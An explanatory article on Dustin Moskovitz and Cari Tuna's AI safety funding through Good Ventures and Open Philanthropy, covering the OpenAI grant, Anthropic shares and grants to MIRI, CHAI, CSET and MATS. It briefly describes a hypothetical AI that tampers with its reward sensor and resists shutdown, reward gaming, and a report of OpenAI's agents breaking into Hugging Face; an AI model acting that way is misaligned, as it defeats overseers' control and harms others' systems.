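# Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's funding of AI safety

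## The donors, their foundation and how a grant is decided

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former newspaper reporter, are the largest individual donors to AI safety and AI governance. AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, most of it technical research. AI governance is work on the laws, policies, company practices and international arrangements that shape how people build and use AI. The couple give through their foundation, Good Ventures, which has no staff of its own. A separate organisation, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), investigates possible grants and recommends which to make. AI accounts for a minority of the giving, and global health has received the most. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025) put the AI safety total at more than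 $580 million out of more than $4 billion.

Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, then left to start Asana, which sells collaboration software. He met Tuna, who was working for the Wall Street Journal, on a blind date in 2009. A year later they signed the Giving Pledge, Bill Gates and Warren Buffett's campaign asking billionaires to promise to give away most of their wealth. They were the youngest couple to have signed, according to The Washington Post's *Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz* (2014), which cited a Forbes estimate of $8.1 billion for his fortune.

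Moskovitz and Tuna founded Good Ventures in 2011, and Tuna took charge of working out how to use the money. They write in *Our Story* that most people told them to follow their passions, which did not help much because they had no favourite cause and wanted to know where money would help most. In an early conversation, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, told them that iodine deficiency, a leading cause of intellectual disability, is easy to prevent by adding iodine to salt. This example gave them a model, and they wondered how many similar problems they had never heard of.

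The couple intend to give away the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes. This requires giving faster than the fortune grows, which they did not do for more than a decade. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* described Good Ventures as only then approaching the necessary level of spending. In the early years, Open Philanthropy had too few people who could find good grants, and more money available than it could give out.

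Good Ventures' *Governance* lists three members of the foundation's board: Tuna as chair, Moskovitz as secretary and treasurer, and Divesh Makan, a partner at the investment firm ICONIQ Capital.

### From GiveWell Labs to Coefficient Giving

GiveWell, which Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched in 2007, recommends charities that have strong evidence behind them. In 2011 it set up a research arm, GiveWell Labs, to look at any cause, including those where strong evidence was unlikely ever to exist. Good Ventures became its partner. Tuna said in an interview for Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that she and Moskovitz chose the partnership over hiring foundation staff because they wanted other donors to be able to use the research.

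The partnership became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and later Open Philanthropy. It left GiveWell on 1 June 2017, by which time the two groups had largely separate staff and quite different standards of evidence. Karnofsky (2017), in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, also worried that Open Philanthropy's more debatable grants could damage GiveWell's reputation for thoroughness. The new organisation was a limited liability company, which meant giving up the tax deduction that a private foundation's operating costs would have earned. But this structure let its staff work on investments in companies, advocacy groups and potentially political contributions, as well as ordinary charitable grants.

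Karnofsky led the organisation from the start. Alexander Berger, another co-founder, joined him as co-chief executive in 2021 and ran the work on global health and wellbeing, while Karnofsky concentrated on causes that might affect the very long-run future, including AI. In July 2023 Berger became sole chief executive and Karnofsky moved to a new post as director of AI strategy (Karnofsky 2023, *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy*). Karnofsky left for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, in April 2024.

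Tuna was Open Philanthropy's president for many years and now chairs the board of its successor, Coefficient Giving. The organization's *Our Structure* lists Tuna, Moskovitz, Hassenfeld and Berger as the board's four members. The adviser is legally separate from its main client, Good Ventures, but the foundation's donors, Tuna and Moskovitz, hold half the adviser's board seats.

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 as it sought to advise many more donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Donors other than Good Ventures were already supplying a growing share of the money, and the organisation turned its programme areas into funds that outsiders could join. It continued its partnership with Good Ventures and expected that partnership to grow.

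### The path of a grant

A grant starts with the choice of a cause, which the organisation judges on three criteria. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little money and attention the problem already attracts, on the theory that the first dollars spent in a field achieve more than later ones. Tractability is how much a funder could contribute to progress. Berger wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that he and his colleagues had come to give more weight to importance and neglectedness, because opportunities for progress appear and disappear unexpectedly and several causes that looked hopeless had advanced.

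Suppose a small American nonprofit wants money to test AI models for dangerous abilities, and AI is already a chosen cause. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* sets out what would usually happen. A staff investigator talks to the group and writes a short note for senior colleagues, to avoid months of work on a project the organisation would not fund. If they agree, the investigator spends one to three months asking what the group would do with different sums and what could go wrong. The applicant spends about 20 hours on this stage. The investigator then writes a fuller argument for a manager and the senior leadership, who normally decide within two weeks. Certain senior staff can skip most of these steps for small grants from a discretionary pool.

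The leadership's approval is only a recommendation to whichever body holds the money, and that body does its own legal checks before paying. In 2024 the median wait for payment was 22 days for American nonprofits and 50 days for American universities. Afterwards the investigator checks in with the grantee, often every six months, and most grantees don't have to submit a formal written report. Renewing a grant requires a new investigation.

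A grant may come from Good Ventures itself or from a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity. The donor gives the money to the charity permanently and then recommends where it should go, but the charity can legally refuse. From mid-2015, most of Open Philanthropy's grants came from such a fund.

So where can the donors say no? In 2016 they could do so on every grant. Open Philanthropy explained that year that an investigator needed the agreement of both Tuna and Karnofsky before a grant could go ahead. By March 2017 it had a formula for how much the two would take on trust, which it named the 50/40/10 rule:

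- For at least 50% of a programme officer's grantmaking, Tuna and Karnofsky had to understand the case and agree with it.
- Up to 40% could go to grants that they could easily imagine supporting if they knew more, even if they remained unpersuaded.
- Up to 10% could meet neither test, subject to some basic checks.

The current process does not require Tuna's signature. The foundation can still refuse at the payment stage, but it almost never does. More than 99.5% of the grants approved by the adviser's leadership have been paid, and most of the exceptions were cancellations or delays that the grantee requested. That figure does not measure the donors' deference, because it leaves out refusals to fund a whole line of work. Staff have little reason to spend three months on a proposal that they know the couple will not fund. Good Ventures made such a refusal in 2024, when it withdrew from several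 areas and stated that the decision was its own and not that of Open Philanthropy's staff.

### The 2016 case for working on AI

Open Philanthropy published a brief first report on the risks of advanced AI in 2015. One of the few existing funding sources it identified was a $10 million gift from Elon Musk to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, which was to pass the money on to researchers. Open Philanthropy also contributed to that round of grants. In May 2016 Karnofsky published two essays that argued much more fully for making AI a priority.

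The first essay, Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), dealt with the size and timing of the change. It defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. The definition did not require anything like a human mind. AI would probably qualify if it could do the work behind most of the world's full-time jobs at roughly the cost of human labour, or if it could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology of comparable historical importance.

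He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years (by 2036) at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that the most thorough possible investigation would also give a figure of at least 10%, and highly confident that it would give at least 1%.

The support for this number was thin, as Karnofsky admitted. The best survey available, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, asked leading researchers by what year there would be a 10% chance of AI that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. Karnofsky gave such surveys little weight because he thought people were answering off the cuff. He relied more on long technical discussions with three researchers who were also close friends: Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who is now the chief executive of Anthropic. Outsiders could not check those conversations,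 and he acknowledged that the three were not a representative sample.

The second essay, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, applied the three criteria. On importance, Karnofsky expected AI to do more good than harm but saw two routes to a global catastrophe. Someone might misuse a very powerful system, or a system might cause an accident by pursuing a badly specified goal. He gave the example of a system that learns by maximising a numerical reward. It could look perfectly safe in testing but, once capable enough, tamper with the sensor that reports the reward and resist anyone who tried to switch it off. He thought a catastrophic accident unlikely overall, because he expected people to take precautions. But he thought the stakes were so much higher than in, say, American policy reform that they more than made up for a 90% chance that the matter would be irrelevant for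 the next 20 years.

Neglectedness was easier to argue, because a large field was making AI more capable and only a few organisations were working on the risks. Most of these had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and few of the organisations' staff were also part of mainstream machine learning. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on Musk's scale, and Musk had by then turned to OpenAI, which was a nonprofit research company at the time.

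Karnofsky's main doubt had long been whether the problem was tractable. He thought AI methods would change so much before transformative AI arrived that any earlier technical work would be useless. He changed his mind partly because transformative AI might come within 20 years, which made the methods of 2016 more likely to still matter. Researchers had also shown him concrete problems that someone could start on at once, such as how to stop a system from gaming its own reward.

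Even so, most of this work might achieve nothing, a risk Open Philanthropy had already accepted. In an April 2016 essay on what it called "hits-based giving", it compared two imaginary grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both prevent an expected 500 deaths, so a funder who cares only about that figure should be indifferent between them. Open Philanthropy was therefore willing to back projects with more than a 90% chance of failure if success would be large enough. Its historical models included the Rockefeller Foundation's crop research, which led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of early work on the contraceptive pill.

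The example is simpler than any real case in AI. A funder can roughly count the deaths a health programme prevents, but in 2016 nobody could say how much a given research grant lowered the risk of a catastrophe that might be decades away, or whether it lowered the risk at all. The expected-value reasoning justified entering the field but gave much less help in choosing between grants.

This is a large part of why the money went towards field-building, which means paying for the people, training and institutions a research field needs rather than for one particular result. Nobody knew which technical problem would matter, but researchers who had spent years on one problem could move to another. Karnofsky argued that having more people with strong technical backgrounds thinking about the risks would be worthwhile even if the first projects produced nothing useful. He also saw few grants ready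 to make and little reward in academic machine learning for taking up the subject, so a funder who wanted good proposals would first have to help develop researchers who could write them. Because a field grows slowly, he treated a 20-year horizon as urgent.

Growing the field also had a practical attraction. Daniel Dewey, who worked on the AI programme, granted that this might be the wrong strategy, but said in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* that it gave the team something to measure. That measure is the number of people working in the field, which can grow quickly without making AI any safer.

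Karnofsky listed his own doubts. Publicity about AI risk could provoke premature regulation, which he thought would probably be unhelpful at the time. The AI companies might end up doing all the necessary research themselves. He also feared an echo chamber, since his closest advisers and much of the effective altruism community already agreed with him. To test this, he and his colleagues asked 35 AI researchers outside their circle for a conversation, making a particular effort to find critics. They spoke to 25, and met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected. This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because a few of the prominent researchers they thought most likely to disagree had declined to talk, and most of those who did talk had not spent much time on the question.

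Tuna was not enthusiastic about AI safety at first either. She told Stanford PACS that for most of her time in philanthropy her heart was in global health, and that she was glad people were working on AI safety, though she did not fully share their sense of urgency. Over the following years, rapid progress in AI and her trust in the colleagues closest to it changed her mind.

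## The 2017 OpenAI grant and the investment in Anthropic

In March 2017, ten months after Karnofsky's essays, Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. The money was general support, which OpenAI could spend on any of its work. Under the deal, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversaw its safety and governance work. Good Ventures recorded the grant on the same terms.

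OpenAI was then a nonprofit little more than a year old, and most of its work went into making AI more capable. Open Philanthropy, which worried about the dangers of advanced AI, was therefore funding one of the groups trying hardest to build it. It published its reasoning because of the grant's size and unusual structure (Open Philanthropy, 2017).

### The case for a board seat

OpenAI first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing a partnership. Open Philanthropy thought the money would probably do some good by itself, but it made the grant mainly for the chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance.

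Open Philanthropy wanted a close relationship with an organisation in industry that was trying to build transformative AI, was already advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It saw two that clearly fitted, OpenAI and Google's DeepMind. It thought such organisations would be essential for giving safety researchers a good place to work, making safety research respectable, and shaping policy discussions if transformative AI looked close.

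Open Philanthropy used the same reasoning to explain the size of the grant. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups that only studied the risks. It also found it very hard to plan more than ten years ahead, so it preferred to be able to react to many possible situations rather than bet on one line of research.

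Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He meant to press for alignment research (work on getting AI systems to do what their designers intend), analysis of future policy problems and good basic research. Some disagreement was likely because OpenAI had launched with a promise to distribute AI broadly, whereas Open Philanthropy thought it might be safer to keep some breakthroughs secure. By 2017, Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear dispute with OpenAI's leaders and thought they largely shared its values.

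Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Dario Amodei's link with Karnofsky's circle predated OpenAI. He had explained how he chose a charity in a guest post on GiveWell's blog, *My donation for 2009 (guest post from Dario Amodei)* (Amodei, 2010).

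Open Philanthropy disclosed the shared house and the engagement on the grant page, which let readers discount its judgement but gave them no independent assessment. Its view that OpenAI was one of the two leading candidates relied largely on its technical advisers, at least two of whom worked at OpenAI. That view held up well, but it was harder for housemates and a future brother-in-law to judge whether OpenAI's leaders shared Open Philanthropy's values.

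Open Philanthropy set itself three questions for later:

- Had the partnership made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did, or to Open Philanthropy's own thinking?
- Was OpenAI still one of the few leading AI research groups?
- How closely did the two organisations' leaders agree about the risks of advanced AI?

It planned an informal review every year and a deeper one at the end of the three years, before any renewal. As of 2024 it had not added a review to the grant page. OpenAI remained a leading group, which answers the second question. On the other two, the public has only later remarks by the people who made the grant.

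### What became of the seat

At first the seat gave Karnofsky a large share of the formal power. After Elon Musk left the board in February 2018, OpenAI (2018) listed only four directors: Karnofsky and three of its founders, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Sam Altman.

Little is public about how Karnofsky used this position. In an online exchange with critics, Moskovitz said he was unsure how much anyone could legally share. By his account, Karnofsky kept raising safety and governance concerns with OpenAI's leaders and encouraged them to spend time on the subject. Moskovitz added that it is hard to establish what any one director has changed. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019, while Karnofsky was on the board.

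Karnofsky served on OpenAI's board until 2021, according to Fortune (2025). That year, Dario and Daniela Amodei and five other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Karnofsky was by then married to Daniela, so if he had stayed, he would have helped govern a direct competitor of his wife's company.

Helen Toner joined OpenAI's board that September. She had worked at Open Philanthropy before moving to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre funded by Open Philanthropy. The board still had a member with similar concerns, but no longer had an Open Philanthropy employee.

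On 17 November 2023, Toner and three other directors removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave. Within five days the company agreed to take Altman back, and Toner lost her board seat as part of the agreement. Altman rejoined the board the following year. Fan and Nguyen, who study the governance of AI companies, connect the conflict to OpenAI's structure, which paired a nonprofit with a for-profit business.

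It would be a stretch to credit or blame the 2017 grant for this episode, because Karnofsky had left the board two years earlier and the three years of funding had ended before he left. But the episode does count against the theory behind the grant, that a formal role in governance would give safety concerns some force. In 2023 the directors used their strongest formal power, and they could not sustain the decision against opposition from the staff and investors.

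### Whether the grant sped up OpenAI

The best-known early criticism, Hoffman (2017), *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, came within weeks. The $30 million grant was only about 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged, so some observers thought Open Philanthropy had got a bargain. Ben Hoffman argued that if the money hardly mattered to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have been getting something else, most likely credibility. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He feared that someone looking for a way to help a year later would find OpenAI among Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants and assume that the safety community endorsed it.

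Hoffman argued in the comments below his post that if $30 million was in fact a lot to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy had substantially enlarged an organisation whose work he thought increased the danger.

A reader who blogs as Aceso Under Glass, and who disclosed a friendship with the person who was the main link between the two organisations, objected that Hoffman had no evidence that OpenAI needed the endorsement. The blogger argued that OpenAI already had money, famous founders and all the talent it wanted, and suggested that it might simply have valued Open Philanthropy's input and charged for the seat to make it easier to refuse everyone else. Hoffman accepted that most of this was probably true but thought it was consistent with his own explanation.

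Years later, Moskovitz defended the grant by describing what he thought would have happened without it. He had reviewed some of the communications from 2016 and discussed the question with Karnofsky. He considered it effectively certain that OpenAI would have started anyway. Without the $30 million, he thought, it would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so done its 2019 fundraising and created its for-profit arm earlier. Alternatively, its first donors might have given more. He hoped that taking part had slowed things down.

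Moskovitz is plainly right that OpenAI did not owe its existence to the grant, because it had already been operating for more than a year. The more serious version of the objection is that without the grant, OpenAI would have had less money or worse terms from investors, and so would have made slower progress. One critic asked why OpenAI would give up something as valuable as a board seat if it had better options. Moskovitz replied that young organisations routinely give seats to their major backers, and that Altman had treated the seat more as a friendly invitation than as a sale.

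Another critic compared OpenAI's research to paying $1 million for each draw from an urn in which one ball in a hundred is a breakthrough. An organisation with only $30 million would have about a 26% chance of finding at least one breakthrough. For an organisation that can already afford a thousand draws, another thirty make almost no difference. The model is crude, but it shows that the grant's effect depends on how much other money OpenAI actually had.

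OpenAI received much less than the pledges suggested. It disclosed in 2024 that its nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, so the grant was closer to a fifth of the donations than to 3%. In the urn model, increasing funding from $105 million to $135 million raises the chance of a breakthrough from about 65% to about 74%.

Moskovitz rejected the analogy, arguing that investors do not wait for one dramatic result before they put in more money. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, which did only AI research for most of its existence, and had watched it raise money repeatedly on a good story and smaller milestones. If investors would have treated OpenAI the same way in 2018, the grant delayed its turn to commercial money and may not have sped up its progress. This is a reasonable guess from someone who knows the business, but he was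 also defending his own grant, and outsiders have not seen the communications he relied on.

The grant's effect on who joined OpenAI could have been larger than the effect of its money. One defender of the grant, who thought it might be Open Philanthropy's best, guessed in 2023 that OpenAI staff with effective altruist motives had brought advanced AI forward by between six months and three years. The defender still thought their presence was probably good overall, because they also did safety work and gained influence. Nor did the defender think most of them were there because of the grant. Amodei and Christiano, for example, had joined before it. Hoffman's worry about credibility is therefore hard to test, because an endorsement may have drawn in more people, but members of the movement were going to OpenAI anyway.

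Karnofsky conceded to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that, other things being equal, faster AI progress is bad because it leaves less time to prepare. But he called the claim that OpenAI had been a negative force "highly debatable", and said much of the grant's purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions.

### The Anthropic shares

The couple invested in Anthropic, and so stood to make money from it. Anthropic named Moskovitz among the backers when it announced its first funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021. He also became a non-voting board observer. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes at length from a November 2026 New York Times story about the investment. According to the story, Moskovitz had fallen out with OpenAI's leaders as OpenAI became more of a business, and Anthropic was supposed to be different.

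In early 2025 the couple transferred their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit so that they would not personally profit from selling them on the public market. Their spokesman, Mike Levine, declined to name the nonprofit. It will still have more to give away if Anthropic's share price rises, and donors who intend to give away nearly everything they own may care about that almost as much as about personal profit.

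Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* that the company's market value was $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day. The New York Times said only that the couple's former stake was worth "billions of dollars". A more precise figure would soon have been out of date. Nine days after the listing, Nolan (2026) wrote in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic's value had slipped closer to $1 trillion.

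Moskovitz told the Times, "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing." He said AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic and every other company at the frontier should slow down.

Personal ties add to the financial one. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president and her brother, Dario Amodei, is chief executive. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that the Amodeis have distanced themselves from effective altruism, but argues that their public entanglement with it still matters.

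### The "doomer industrial complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", by which he meant a network of groups that wealthy effective altruists pay to spread fear. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traced the charge to research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology culture. Weiss-Blatt mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to it. She attributed more than $1 billion in funding to a few donors: Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the exchange FTX. She named Open Philanthropy as by far the largest source and called the result a top-down movement.

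Funding is concentrated, and the couple do not hide that they are the largest donors. The evidence is much weaker for Sacks's further claim that the money created the distrust. He cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries also differ in their media, politics and economies, so the gap does not show how much effect any donor had. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, and seldom about human extinction. If the donors had manufactured public opinion, the public would probably share their fears.

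Adelstein also argued that wealthy people's concern about a risk is no reason to dismiss it. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson replied that the organization saw both enormous potential and unprecedented risks in AI, and that it supported nonpartisan work to manage those risks.

A different accusation, about the Anthropic shares, spread in September 2026. In a long post on X, the blogger Kevin Bass named Good Ventures as the holder and wrote that the shares had grown from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, making up most of the foundation's portfolio (Bass 2026). He concluded that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, could not judge Anthropic independently because its funders relied on Anthropic's success. He also accused the same funders of paying for alarming journalism about AI, and so of selling both the problem and the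 solution. According to *Anthropic大瓜被扒出* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, nearly 6 million people viewed the post within days, and Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher and critic of predictions of AI doom, shared it.

The couple have not confirmed Bass's figures or his identification of Good Ventures. Both are at least possible. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* lists total assets of $7.94 billion in 2024, before the transfer. If $7.7 billion of Anthropic shares were added, the shares would make up about half of the new total.

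Bass's claim that many of METR's funders would go under if Anthropic did is harder to reconcile with the accounts. Good Ventures had expenses of $377 million in 2024, and its assets from before the transfer could have covered about 21 years at that rate. But the foundation has since sped up its spending. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures would give $4.5 billion between 2026 and 2028 to programmes recommended by GiveWell. Spending on that scale would use up the older assets much sooner and make any Anthropic shares more important. The money goes to causes such as malaria nets and vaccines, and it far exceeds everything the couple had given to AI safety by 2025.

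Bass wrote that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll", but that does not follow from his numbers, even if they are all right. A grant from a foundation that owns shares in a company is not a payment from the company, and Anthropic does not decide who receives it. The defensible part of his argument is that a safety group may hesitate to publish something that would shrink its main donor's fortune. Proving this would require evidence from the group's behaviour, such as a softened finding or a dropped evaluation, and Bass gives no example in his post.

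His theory also fits opposite kinds of behavior. He argued that the groups could not risk disrupting Anthropic's growth, yet he treated Jacob Coxon as a product of the same network. Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. If praise of Anthropic and attacks on the company both confirm the theory, no conduct by a safety group could count against it.

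Many safety advocates have turned against the company. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside its San Francisco headquarters against using AI to build more powerful AI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. These examples do not clear every group the couple fund, since people who take no money from them are free to criticise the company. Moskovitz's own call for Anthropic to slow down is better evidence, because he made it as the shares went on sale and a slowdown would be unlikely to raise their price.

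The financial dependence can be a problem even if everyone acts in good faith. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on how much those companies are worth. One of her examples is Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit with a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. OpenAI brought it in to investigate after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Berger expects fortunes made in AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic executives and a likely main channel for the new money. This would give Coefficient Giving a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic's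 shareholders, whatever happens to the couple's old stake. Berger told Semafor that companies should not necessarily be regulating themselves, and that philanthropy was well placed to help create guardrails.

In October 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that it would donate any equity it receives from investments in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys mosquito nets. According to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), the aim is to keep Coefficient Giving's AI policy work credibly independent, so that by default neither it nor Good Ventures keeps a financial interest in the companies it funds. The commitment applies to future equity, and the couple acquired their Anthropic shares years earlier.

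## Grants to research and policy groups, 2016 to 2026

Open Philanthropy's largest early AI grant by far went to OpenAI, but many of the others went to small research groups, universities and training programmes, in line with the 2016 field-building plan. Open Philanthropy funded two of the research groups, a think tank and a training programme for years.

### MIRI

As early as 2001, the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was writing in depth about how to give an advanced AI the right goals. By 2016 it had a budget of about $2 million a year and worked mainly on "agent foundations", highly theoretical research on how to design a reliable reasoning machine. One problem it studied was how such a machine should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove.

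This work fitted no established academic field, so Open Philanthropy set up its own review. It asked MIRI for its five best recent results and divided them among four technical advisers, including Amodei and Christiano, and eight outside academics. Dewey spent about 100 more hours trying to understand the research programme. Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy likened the five results to what an intelligent graduate student might produce unsupervised in one to three years. The advisers agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method behind today's leading models.

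In August 2016, Open Philanthropy therefore recommended giving MIRI $500,000 rather than $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It was unsure that its reviewers were right, partly because Christiano, who had thought about these problems the longest, was the most optimistic of the advisers. It also credited MIRI with drawing attention to the problem early and bringing people into the field, but believed that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had put some mainstream researchers off the subject.

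MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they would have too little time for discussion. If MIRI was right, the review was a poor way to tell good work from bad.

The next grant, fourteen months later, was much larger, at $3.75 million over three years, or about half of MIRI's budget. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* attributes the increase largely to one very positive review by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation. The review was of "logical induction", MIRI's work on the probability problem. Logical induction was one of the five results from 2016, but none of the outside academics had seen it because MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Open Philanthropy had also made several other AI grants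 by then and worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a strong endorsement.

Open Philanthropy was still sceptical on balance after considering its advisers' views. It gave the money because it now had better grounds for thinking that MIRI's research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable. This reasoning is consistent with hits-based giving, but it lets one enthusiastic expert outweigh several lukewarm ones and makes it hard to say what would persuade Open Philanthropy to stop. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $2.65 million in 2019, when it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and $7.7 million in 2020.

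### A centre at Berkeley

In the same month as the first MIRI grant, Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote one of the most widely used AI textbooks, led the center.

Russell already had money for his own research and students. According to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*, a centre would help other researchers learn about AI safety and consider a career in it, and would let those already in the field spend more time on it. Open Philanthropy also hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would establish the subject as part of mainstream machine learning, which MIRI could not do from outside academia.

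The case that Open Philanthropy's money would make a difference was stronger for Russell's centre than for OpenAI. Russell did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new funding, and Open Philanthropy knew of nobody else likely to provide it soon.

When it made the grant, Open Philanthropy recorded a forecast of a 50% chance that in two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would think it had a reasonably good reputation in the field. This was a fairly easy test, since one friendly adviser could satisfy the second condition. In January 2021, Open Philanthropy renewed its support with about $12 million over five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. That averaged about $2.4 million a year, more than twice the original rate.

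### A think tank for Washington

Policy grants carried an extra difficulty because a successful campaign for the wrong policy might do harm, while a failed research project usually does none. For example, tighter regulation in America and Europe could reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it could shift AI development to countries with lower safety standards.

Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* uses a hypothetical $1 million grant to show how much the risk of doing harm matters. If the grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, its expected benefit is 40 units. If it also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected benefit falls to 20 units, and each unit costs $50,000 instead of $25,000. Open Philanthropy could tolerate many grants that achieved nothing, but far fewer that did harm. It therefore put much of its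 governance money into research, training and advice, and was cautious about backing particular policies.

The largest such grant, made in January 2019, gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It was nearly twice the size of the OpenAI grant. Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, had run the American intelligence community's research agency.

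Open Philanthropy expected governments to make more and more decisions about AI, and wanted them to have good technical advice. It thought national security officials in particular cared too much about staying ahead technologically, since a country with the best AI can still suffer an accident or provoke a rival into striking first. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* relied heavily on Matheny and his team in arguing for a new institution, because they combined government experience with an unusual concern about these risks. Open Philanthropy feared that the think tank might be premature or might lead to AI regulation too early, and said it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left.

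By August 2021, Dewey Murdick had replaced Matheny as director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Open Philanthropy added $8 million in January 2021 and in August recommended another $38.9 million over three years, as Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* records. This brought its total support for the center to about $102 million.

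By then, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published more than 120 reports. Former employees worked at the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress. CSET had kept growing after its founding director left, one of the things Open Philanthropy had worried it might not do. Whether its advice made policy safer is harder to judge from reports, citations and jobs.

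### From a student project to MATS

MATS, short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, pairs people who want to enter AI safety research with experienced mentors. Berger traces it to a $250,000 grant in 2019, when it was a side project of students linked to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. Its first cohort had five fellows, and the program had no permanent full-time staff.

The sum and year match a grant described in Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Global Catastrophic Risk Education*. That grant went to two academics who taught a course called "Preventing Human Extinction", to fund student research, a speaker series and similar activities. If Berger meant this grant, one of the field's main training programmes grew out of general support for student education.

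Later grants to MATS rose as the programme grew. Open Philanthropy gave about $1 million for the second cohort in 2022, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program (2022)*, then $1.5 million for the third. By June 2024, two grants for the sixth and seventh cohorts totalled $3.4 million (Good Ventures' *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*).

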